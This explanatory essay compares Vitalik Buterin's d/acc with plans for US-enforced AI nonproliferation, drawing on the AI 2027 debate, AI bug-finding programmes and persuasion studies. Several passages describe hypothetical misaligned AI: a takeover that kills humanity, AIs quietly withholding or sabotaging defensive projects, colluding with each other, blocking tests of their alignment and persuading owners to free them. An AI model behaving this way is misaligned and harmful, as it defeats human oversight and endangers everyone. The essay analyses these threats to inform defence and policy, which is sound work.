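# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc as a decentralized alternative to US-enforced AI nonproliferation

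## What is d/acc, and which plan for superintelligence does it oppose?

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin coined the name d/acc for a programme to speed up inventions that protect people and spread power, and to be more careful with those that help attackers or put everyone under one authority. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. The programme covers vaccines, air filters, encryption and voting tools, but the sharpest dispute about it concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

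Many people who expect superintelligence soon believe that a responsible party must build it first and then keep it out of other hands. In the American version, that party is a US-led coalition, which would prevent everyone else from building or obtaining the technology. This plan is called US-enforced nonproliferation because people usually compare it to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Buterin objects that the winner of such a race would become a hegemon, a single actor (human or AI) strong enough to overrule everyone else, and that no one could correct it if it went wrong.

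Buterin outlined Ethereum in late 2013, when he was nineteen. It is a network of independently run computers that keep a shared ledger and run programs on it, with no company in charge. His essays, many of which appear in his collection *Proof of Stake*, have guided Ethereum's community ever since.

Buterin has developed the case for d/acc in four essays. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) introduced the idea on 27 November 2023. A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for technology and free markets. Ten days earlier, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom it reinstated within the week. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), published on 5 January 2025, reviewed a year of replies. The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that defences might take half a century to build while superintelligence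 might be six years away. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, discussed a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one branch of the scenario, a misaligned AI, meaning one that does not reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, kills humanity by 2030.

The latest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), responds only to Alexander, who had opposed SURA. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that people who think their AI company is gambling with the world should quit and say so publicly. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander still favours a global pause. But Alexander also wants to keep open the option of a "Plan C", in which safety-minded labs extend their lead and pause near the end to make their AI safe.

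People on both sides liked the first essay. The podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, thought it might be the only thing that Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had both shared with approval. The later essays are harder for both sides to like because Buterin has to say what he would do about particular plans.

### The case for US-enforced nonproliferation

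The best-known version of the plan is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, two months after he lost his job at OpenAI. He had worked there on the team charged with controlling superhuman AI. The essay's argument has four steps, and each makes the next more urgent.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the power superintelligence would confer. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it speeds up its own improvement. He estimates that going from human-level to vastly superhuman systems would take about a year, according to the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Those systems then speed up every other science, including weapons research. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that this sets superintelligence apart from stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, each of which changed one part of warfare. His example of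 a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with newer technology defeated a large Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about a hundred hours. He thinks a lead of a few years in AI could open a much wider military gap.

Aschenbrenner thinks that China can still compete to build superintelligence, and that a Chinese victory might permanently impose a totalitarian regime on the world. Spies could also steal a finished model by copying its weights, the trained numbers that make it work. And an actor with no bad intentions could lose control of what it had built.

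The third step appeals to people who care about safety. Suppose a lab needs six months to align its AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A lab two years ahead of its nearest rival can pause to do this work and still finish first, but a lab only two months ahead would lose the race to a rival that kept going. Aschenbrenner therefore calls a healthy lead the "margin of error" for the dangerous period.

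In the last step of the plan, once rivals can see that they have lost, the leader offers them the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promises not to interfere in their affairs, and they accept limits in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a similar bargain, in which states without the bomb agree not to acquire it and get help with civilian nuclear power. Aschenbrenner writes that "only American leadership" offers a realistic path to such a regime.

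This is a strong argument against standing aside, because if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, an American who refuses to race mostly changes who wins. Its later steps are weaker. A lead gives the leader time, but the leader has no obligation under this argument to spend that time on safety instead of on a bigger lead. The bargain also assumes that the winner controls its own AI, which Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* identifies as one of the conditions the whole proposal depends on.

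Two other texts usually appear alongside Aschenbrenner's, but they recommend different things. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its chip supply, building AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat while offering a share of the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support, until its worst adversaries were better off joining too. Aschenbrenner instead expects Washington to take charge of the leading labs and then settle terms with a beaten rival.

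*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, supports nonproliferation but rejects the race. They argue that if a state openly sought AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking the data centres. They call the resulting deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", and it would restrain the United States as well as China. Their nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and rogue actors, because the great powers share an interest in keeping AI that could help make weapons away from them. So they accept the second of Aschenbrenner's steps but think that acting on the first would start a war. The three texts therefore don't form a single "US plan", since they disagree about whether anyone should try to win the race.

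In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for a law with five principles, including a legal "speed limit" on using new models to build their successors. According to Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days; Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Even these short delays are hard to reconcile with a strategy of building as fast as possible to stay ahead. Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than his forecasts about politics, since commercial deals multiplied and export controls loosened instead of the tightening he expected. His plan needs Washington to act like a wartime government, but the government has so far been less disciplined than that.

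### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most fundamental argument for a global enforcer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it does not depend on the enforcer being American. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than prudence, and it has no way to put a ball back. For example, he argues, if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon in a kitchen from sand and a microwave oven, cities could not have survived the discovery.

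Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no body can reliably settle the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody will always want to cause such devastation. Leaving it means far stronger policing, far stronger global governance, or both. As a thought experiment, Bostrom sketches a form of policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret. He acknowledges the danger of tyranny.

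If superintelligence is a black ball, a single gap in enforcement may be enough to destroy civilization. Buterin responded in July 2025 that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that in a world without a hegemon, one state's apparatus for hunting threats looks like a threat to its neighbours, who respond in kind. He also warned that a powerful AI could seize a top-down defence system and use it to attack.

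Both reasons count against relying on an enforcer, but they don't show that adequate defences can be built. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that he too would choose armour over hunting if he could, but that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because people can't wear body armour all day. He would decide case by case. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, considered the possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and that anyone could make once they knew how. If these exist, he argued, d/acc is a good start but leaves out the main problem, which is how to avoid learning the recipes. Nielsen thinks ignorance may be the only sensible policy toward such knowledge. That policy would be hard to carry out without some kind of enforcer, so his objection lends support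 to the approach Buterin wants to avoid.

### Why easy defence might favour free government

d/acc rests on a claim about the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with protecting against attack in a given field and state of technology. Where defence is easy, fewer people die and less property is destroyed. In the 2023 essay, Buterin also argues that communities that can easily protect themselves do not need a strong ruler to do it, so open and decentralized government has a better chance of lasting. He expects easy attack to lead to a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

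Buterin's evidence is mostly geographic. He points to mountainous Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and to Zomia, an upland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, long escaped the control of states in the valleys. He finds the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where horsemen could ride in from any side. He also borrows the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between sea powers, which are protected by water but can still trade across it, and land powers, which have to fear their neighbours.

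These cases show little more than that the mechanism is plausible. Buterin chose them because they fit, and counterexamples are easy to find. Afghanistan is mountainous but has little history of liberal government. The sea protected Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, yet they ran a military regime that closed most of the country's ports. Mongolia has held competitive elections since 1990 despite its open steppe. The sea protected liberties in Britain but did not protect Bengal from British rule.

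In his January 2025 essay, Buterin says he wants defence like Switzerland's and Zomia's, not like the lords and castles of feudalism. His castle example is a useful counterexample, because castles were excellent for defence but also made lords harder to remove. The effect on liberty therefore depends on who holds the defences, and decentralization has to be a separate aim because easy defence alone will not bring it about. The argument from terrain is also hard to apply to technology, because a mountain range slows every invading army, year after year, whereas a software flaw, once someone finds it, exposes every machine that runs the software.

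A smaller piece of evidence, from Ethereum, explains better than the mountains do why Buterin cares so much about defence. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which topped up donations to public projects through quadratic funding, a scheme that gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. In the fourth round, some of the biggest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project in the next round, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are reasonably good at rewarding what they like but very bad at punishing what they don't, which is why even democratic organisations tend to leave punishment to a central board. Defensive technology reduces the need for punishment. Faster vaccines leave less reason to pursue people who spread a disease, and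 secure computers leave less reason to chase every hacker across borders.

### Four fields of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology by whether it protects physical things or information, then divides physical defence by scale. At the large scale, he is less interested in missile shields than in infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion. Starlink is an awkward example for an advocate of decentralization, because one company, SpaceX, owns the network and can switch it off.

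At the small scale of biology, one of Buterin's favoured tools is far-UVC, ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and that researchers hope is safe to use in occupied rooms. It fits d/acc well because a ceiling lamp protects whoever is in the room, doesn't require anyone's obedience and would be hard to turn into a weapon.

Buterin also divides the defence of information in two, according to how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence protects against attacks where they readily agree, such as breaking into a wallet or flooding a website with traffic. One technology for this is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The holder of a digital passport could prove to a voting site that they are a citizen and have not already voted, without disclosing which citizen they are. Info defence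 deals with cases where people dispute who the attacker is, as with rumours and propaganda. Buterin's example is Community Notes on Twitter (now X), whose algorithm favours corrections approved by users across the political spectrum over those that are merely popular.

Buterin admits that borderline technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, and Nielsen thinks the problem is harder than Buterin suggests. Nuclear states have described their arsenals as defensive, and a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though no one would call vaccines an offensive technology. Most technologies serve both purposes. A far-UVC lamp is easy to classify as defensive, but an AI that finds flaws in software is harder because the software's owner and an attacker both want the list of flaws.

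### Neither full speed nor standing still

Followers of e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", want nearly all technology to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of their impatience, especially with slow drug approvals, and describes d/acc as a more selective branch of their movement. He disagrees with them about AI and weapons. He observes that enthusiasm for American military technology relies on the assumption that America will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future, and he asks whether an accelerationist has to be an "America maximalist". He doesn't think decentralizing the acceleration solves the problem either. In January 2025 he wrote that if many people hold powerful means of attack, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in power permanently.

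General caution fails, in his view, for the opposite reason. Delay costs lives, since growth and medicine have done so much good, and in any world short of a totalitarian one the advantage goes to whoever cheats. He allows that restraint can work for a while and names nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far. He does not think it can work forever. (He does support slowing down superintelligence in particular, so the gap between d/acc and caution is narrower on AI than on anything else.)

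The idea of choosing which technologies to speed up is older than d/acc. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, call it differential technology development, and Buterin says that for them d/acc is a rebranding of this idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis puts him in conflict with supporters of US-enforced nonproliferation, who also want protective technology to come first but would put one coalition in charge of it.

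Buterin says in his 2023 essay that the pursuit of profit will not by itself lead to the right technologies, but Nielsen notes that he never says how the market ought to change. Safety is largely a public good, and companies produce too little of it because people benefit whether or not they pay. Nielsen cites the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines, who he estimates captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

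Buterin addressed the funding problem in January 2025 and conceded that d/acc makes it worse, because avoiding central points of control rules out many of the usual ways to make money. Most of the leading projects in its fields were proprietary. He proposes better ways to fund public goods, such as "deep funding", in which human jurors compare small samples of projects and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands more. This method determines how to divide money, but someone still has to supply it. His own biodefence fund, Balvi, got its money from what he calls an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, in 2021. States, by contrast, can tax, and a US-led project could draw on the Pentagon's budget.

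### What Buterin has said about the plan itself

In his essays, Buterin mostly attacks AI hegemony and racing in general. The central proposals he considered in 2023 were not American. One was a multinational consortium with sole rights to build the most advanced AI, which he thought would turn into a minimal world government. To see whether people would trust any such body, he ran nine polls on social media, asking whether they preferred a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI for a single group or a ten-year delay for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls are weak evidence of public opinion because, as Nielsen remarked, people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency will naturally dislike central control.

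Buterin also had little faith in a world where many competing AIs hold each other in check. Keeping Ethereum decentralized had taken constant, deliberate effort, and he feared that the strongest AI might improve itself so fast that no one could restore the balance. He preferred to build AI as a tool that extends human thinking, with brain-computer interfaces later on, so that people would remain part of whatever became superintelligent. By July 2025 he was giving more weight to the balance of power. He argued that defence becomes unrealistic precisely when one actor gets far ahead, so spreading the technology matters.

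Buterin has replied directly only once to the idea of American enforcement after an American victory, in a short passage of his January 2025 essay. He names Aschenbrenner there and describes the plan as racing to a decisive advantage, then more or less forcing China to sign a protocol that limits how many machines it may run. Buterin calls this risky and says it could "combine the flaws of multipolar races and centralization", with haste before the victory and a single point of failure after it. If the world has to limit anyone, he would rather it limit everyone equally, through cooperation that he admits is hard work.

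*Contra Scott on SURA* criticizes different targets, Alexander's Plan C and a post by an American entrepreneur that Buterin finds openly domineering. He grants that Alexander's tone is far more thoughtful but says the two plans are nearly the same in practice, because under both the good side must accelerate so that it has time to act before the bad side catches up. On the separate question of what either side would do to latecomers afterwards, his most specific answer is still the January 2025 passage, which appears among his own proposals for restricting AI, including legal liability and an emergency cut in the world's computing power. He accepts that someone may need the power to stop a dangerous AI, but he does not want Washington, or anyone else, to hold it alone.

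## Could defence hold against a superintelligence?

The darker branch of AI 2027 ends with an AI called Consensus-1 killing almost everyone in mid-2030, first with engineered diseases and then with drones that hunt the survivors. Buterin, replying in July 2025, disputes that ending but leaves aside whether superintelligence will come that soon or be misaligned. He objects that the leading AI gains "godlike economic and destructive powers" within a few years while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in people's buildings. Much of the later argument is about whether that second AI would exist and whose side it would be on.

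### Stopping an epidemic

Against disease, Buterin would combine cleaner air, constant testing and stronger immune systems. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing lamps would clean the air. Testing would let people know within hours that they were infected, and would also screen the environment for unknown viruses. Ordinary PCR tests can't find unknown viruses because they copy genetic sequences the tester already knows, so he wants methods that can read new ones. For the immune system, he hopes for treatments that work against many infections and that local producers can make easily.

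Buterin roughly estimates that better air quality would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude immune boost by a factor of 1.5. Together, he says, these would reduce it by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

Measles is a hard test because one case leads to roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, which is the right assumption for a new disease. Buterin's three factors multiply to 18, which brings measles down to between 0.7 and 1.0 new infections per case. An outbreak shrinks below 1.0, so his claim just about holds. But it fails at the bottom of his range, where a tenfold cut leaves 1.2 to 1.8 new infections per case. At those rates, 100 initial cases would lead to at least 600 new ones in the tenth round of infection, compared with about three at a rate of 0.7.

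The multiplication also assumes that each measure reaches everyone. Suppose the cleaner air covers only half of the places where people infect each other. Its factor of 4 drops to 1.6, the combined factor falls from 18 to about 7, and measles spreads again, with each case infecting 1.7 to 2.5 other people. The result therefore depends heavily on how many buildings get the equipment and how many people obey the quarantine. An attacker could also choose something worse than measles. Buterin does not expect a clean win for humanity. He calls a full biological war with an AI extremely dangerous, and he admits that these measures do nothing about mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks people could defend against those too.

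Buterin sets three preconditions for protecting more than "a small community of hobbyists". Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, so that Consensus-1 does not command every police force. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin treats local control of security as a political choice that governments could still get wrong, for instance by all depending on the American data company Palantir. Pessimists tend to write off the other two conditions, so he argues for them at length.

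### Finding the bugs first

Buterin thinks software security will end up strongly favouring the defender, though many security professionals think attackers will always find a way in. If good bug-finding AI is openly available, a developer can run it on every new piece of code and fix what it finds before release. An attacker with the same tool would then find little. He also points to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw does less damage. He wants the same standard for hardware.

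Buterin's evidence includes a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of well-made code, but this is weak support, taken from a survey that an OpenAI research tool compiled. His argument from consistency is stronger: if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a person, can't write code without such bugs, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 supposes.

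Buterin expects some bugs to survive, either because people's intentions are too complicated to specify or because nobody cares enough about unimportant software. He says neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. But the first surely applies in part, because the software that runs a power grid or a hospital has to encode complicated decisions about who may do what.

A large practical test began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched a programme giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and these partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed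 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Those organisations were checking their own code, as Buterin recommends. Progress has been much slower where one party finds the flaw and another has to fix it. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 suspected flaws on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, many without that outside review, and had fixed 629, about one in eight. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

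The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger rather than the dashboard's total. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, which casts some doubt on the 94.2%. Attackers had used just two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. But these counts cover only part of the programme, because nobody outside can see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's figures for business customers suggest that this hidden part could be large. Those customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, a pace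 they reached mostly because they didn't have to wait for anyone else.

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Firefox's developers publish some fixes before users receive the updated browser, so anyone can read a fix and work out the flaw it corrects. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, used published fixes to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them.

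One of the flaws reported in the Glasswing update bears directly on Buterin's second precondition. It was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and it would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have since fixed it, but a thousand cities with independent security services could all be compromised by one such flaw if they relied on the same library.

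By late October the strain was public. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a "Black October" of critical vulnerability disclosures and overworked emergency teams, which Lambert interprets as the system working. He expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. This is compatible with Buterin's endgame. Buterin had warned of a bad interim if only attackers had a superhuman bug finder, but the events of 2026 suggest that the interim is difficult even when selected defenders get one first.

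### A loyal AI against a persuader

An AI that could talk people out of defending themselves would not need to get past their other defences. Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. A superintelligent persuader would then face the person plus "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" helping them. His early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He also welcomes the internet splitting into smaller communities, because no single channel would then reach everyone. He doubts that everyone could have such protection within the few years covered by AI 2027, and suggests that it may be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions.

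Two experiments give some idea of the threat from AI persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 participants use a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

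This is mildly good news for Buterin, because a second AI can notice and answer open argument much more easily than a hidden slant. But neither experiment gave people a loyal adviser, so they tested the attack and not his defence. And in AI 2027, corporate and political leaders trust the leading AI and take its advice openly, which is closer to the condition that moved people by 21 points.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, makes the more basic objection that in the branch where everyone dies, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American company, mistakenly believes it has. Its Chinese rival has raced just as hard and has the same problem, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese-made adviser anyway. Eli Lifland, another co-author, thinks it may matter more whether people can tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one by 2028. The AIs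 would have to prevent humans from getting such a test, which Lifland considers feasible for superintelligence but perhaps difficult for systems only somewhat better than humans.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. He thinks humans could have cures for ageing and still be helpless. In his scenario, the leading companies and their AIs spend 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors. Nearly all the marvellous technology that appears comes from misaligned AIs that work towards the same goal, and they would withhold anything that might stop them.

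Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how AI might speed up its own development, asked whether they could do this without being detected. He imagined OpenBrain's staff asking their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI not to hold back. He conceded that a real company probably would not make that much effort.

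Kokotajlo replied by comparing a misaligned AI to OpenAI. He argued that outside experts could easily list ten ways for OpenAI to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and that it was quite possibly doing none of them, but that few people were alarmed because they disagreed about what it should do. A misaligned AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive work and skip the projects that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that OpenBrain's employees would have far more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the company were united behind d/acc and distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a handful of worried junior employees.

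Davidson's check could work, but only if leaders are suspicious before they have proof. It also catches missing ideas more easily than poor work. An AI could propose every item on the experts' list and then build a poor version of the one that mattered, which is how the researcher Abram Demski expected an AI to carry out sabotage. Catching that requires independent engineers, or an independent AI good enough to inspect the work.

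Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that anyone would start building defences in time. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of chatbot-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Even Covid-19, he added, had not led to massive investment in fast defences. Glasswing is a partial exception, since Anthropic began it before releasing models of that strength to the public, though only after such a model existed. Repairs are still far behind discoveries.

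Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write an alternative scenario, with a page on defensive work that could start now, a page on the point where events diverge from AI 2027, and up to three pages on how misaligned AIs then fail to take over by about 2035. He predicted that timing would be a problem, because it might be impossible to build the loyal advisers before 2028, when OpenBrain's AI could already be undermining anyone who tried. He later made the same request to Davidson, but nobody in the discussion took it up. Such a scenario would not prove anything by itself, but to write one, Buterin would have to say who installs the filters, when, and with whose AI.

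### After a failed first strike

Buterin argues that defences don't all have to work, because a high chance of an attack even partly failing would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's three preconditions might prevent a sudden, total victory. He also suspects that real events would be messier than AI 2027, which he and his co-authors kept simple partly for length. But he doesn't think surviving the first attack is enough. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

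The deterrent is weaker if the AI expects to win the war anyway, because a failed first strike would only delay it. Deterrence works if the AI could lose the war, or if it would lose more by attacking than it gains by continuing to cooperate. Even then, the AI might wait while its factories build more robots, so the delay helps humanity only if defence improves faster than the AI's army.

Finnveden noted that Buterin's first precondition is supposed to deal with the army too, because local control would mean that no single AI commands all the forces even inside the United States. He doubted that police forces with their own AIs could match a national military, but suggested that the military itself might buy from several companies. Kokotajlo thought Washington would reject that arrangement because it would slow the race with China, and because officials would already trust OpenBrain's AI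 and be listening to its advice. (Several separate AIs would also help less if they were all misaligned and worked together.)

### How long a lead is too long?

Kokotajlo grants that a friendly AI could foil any particular attack, including a biological one, if it prepared the right countermeasures in time. He fears that an AI six months behind the leading one would be too far behind, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the weaker one had missed. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, even while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months.

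Davidson thinks a six-month lag is survivable. Factories, robots and other physical infrastructure take years to build, however good the AI's designs are, so the defenders would have time to respond. He adds that this makes a world in which only one lab solves alignment less frightening, and is a reason not to merge everyone into one project. His argument is strongest against an invasion by robots. It is weaker against hacking and persuasion, which need little new construction. Slow building also delays the filters and lamps that Buterin relies on.

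The lags measured today are close to Kokotajlo's two thresholds. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best downloadable model. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights in November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better downloadable model comes out. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and found an average lag of four months between January and May.

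Open-weight models are further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers slightly older models and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap seems to be narrowing, but it is still widest in the field where Buterin's plan most depends on defenders having good tools of their own.

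Kokotajlo's condition concerns companies, and the position among companies is better. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. So three American companies were probably within three months of each other, at least in the models they sold.

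These comparisons leave out models the labs haven't released publicly. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic was still withholding Mythos-class models from the public more than six weeks after it gave Glasswing's partners access. The lag that matters for defence is between the strongest model anyone has and the strongest one defenders can use, and no public index measures it.

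The lag could also change once AI was doing most of the research. Suppose AI let the leader make progress ten times as fast as today while its rivals continued at their present speed. In the three months a rival took to reach the leader's old position, the leader would make what is now two and a half years of progress. If the rivals sped up just as much, they would reach that position in about nine days. The reassurance from today's three-month lag therefore depends on several companies getting the speed-up at about the same time.

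## Why does Buterin reject even a well-meaning holder of superintelligence?

Buterin objects to one lab or government getting so far ahead that nobody could catch it, even if the people in charge sincerely wanted everyone to benefit. Many advocates of racing would call that outcome a success. In July 2025 he gave three reasons for objecting. If the leader's AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody would be left who could resist it. The leading labs' ties to the military make it less likely that a good alignment would last. And no one has shown how humanity would later stop depending on one mind.

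### An error that nobody can correct

Good intentions don't help if the lab fails to align its AI. In AI 2027, the leaders of the American lab believe that their AI is loyal, but they are mistaken. If several powers are roughly equal, the others may notice such a mistake in time and fight back. A hegemon by definition has no rivals strong enough to do that. Someone who gives a lab a 90% chance of aligning its AI therefore has to accept that a failure in the other 10% of cases may be irreversible.

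The human holder can also go wrong. In 2023 Buterin quoted a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why even large despotic empires left some places free: a distant ruler could not watch everyone and had to rely on local officials. Modern transport made distant places easier to reach, and he fears that AI will do the watching. OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worried that similar tools would let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, control a country. An army of robots would also remove the check of individual judgement, which he credits with preventing nuclear wars and opening the Berlin Wall.

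These worries apply even to a well-meaning holder because holders change. American presidents leave office, and OpenAI's board removed the lab's chief executive in a day in November 2023. A successor would inherit the surveillance and the robots without having earned the trust people placed in the first holder.

### What an army would want from it

The military argument applies to the AI's training as well as its owner. A lab that sells to the public has good reason to train its AI not to help with violence or deception, while an army may need help with both. Every exception made for military use makes the AI's rules harder to state and test. How much this matters is uncertain, and armies also have a strong incentive to build AI that obeys its commanders. But an AI that reliably obeyed its commander would still be dangerous to anyone the commander turned against.

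This counts most heavily against a state-led plan, in which the military is part of the enforcement. A lab-led plan could in principle exclude the military, but a company close to superintelligence would have trouble keeping its own government away. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of the leading labs for roughly this reason.

### Living under a kind ruler

For his 2023 essay, Buterin asked people to name a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, where AIs called Minds look after humans generously. Buterin compares these humans to pets because the Minds are completely in charge, and even the human heroes are usually carrying out a Mind's plans.

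Buterin doesn't think it would help to keep ordinary humans formally in command, as in Star Trek. He suggests imagining that you are legally the slave of an eight-year-old. If you could talk to the child for long enough, you could probably persuade them to sign a paper setting you free. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage over its owners. Even one that wanted to give power back would have to give it to people far less capable than itself, who might by then rely on it for food, medicine and defence.

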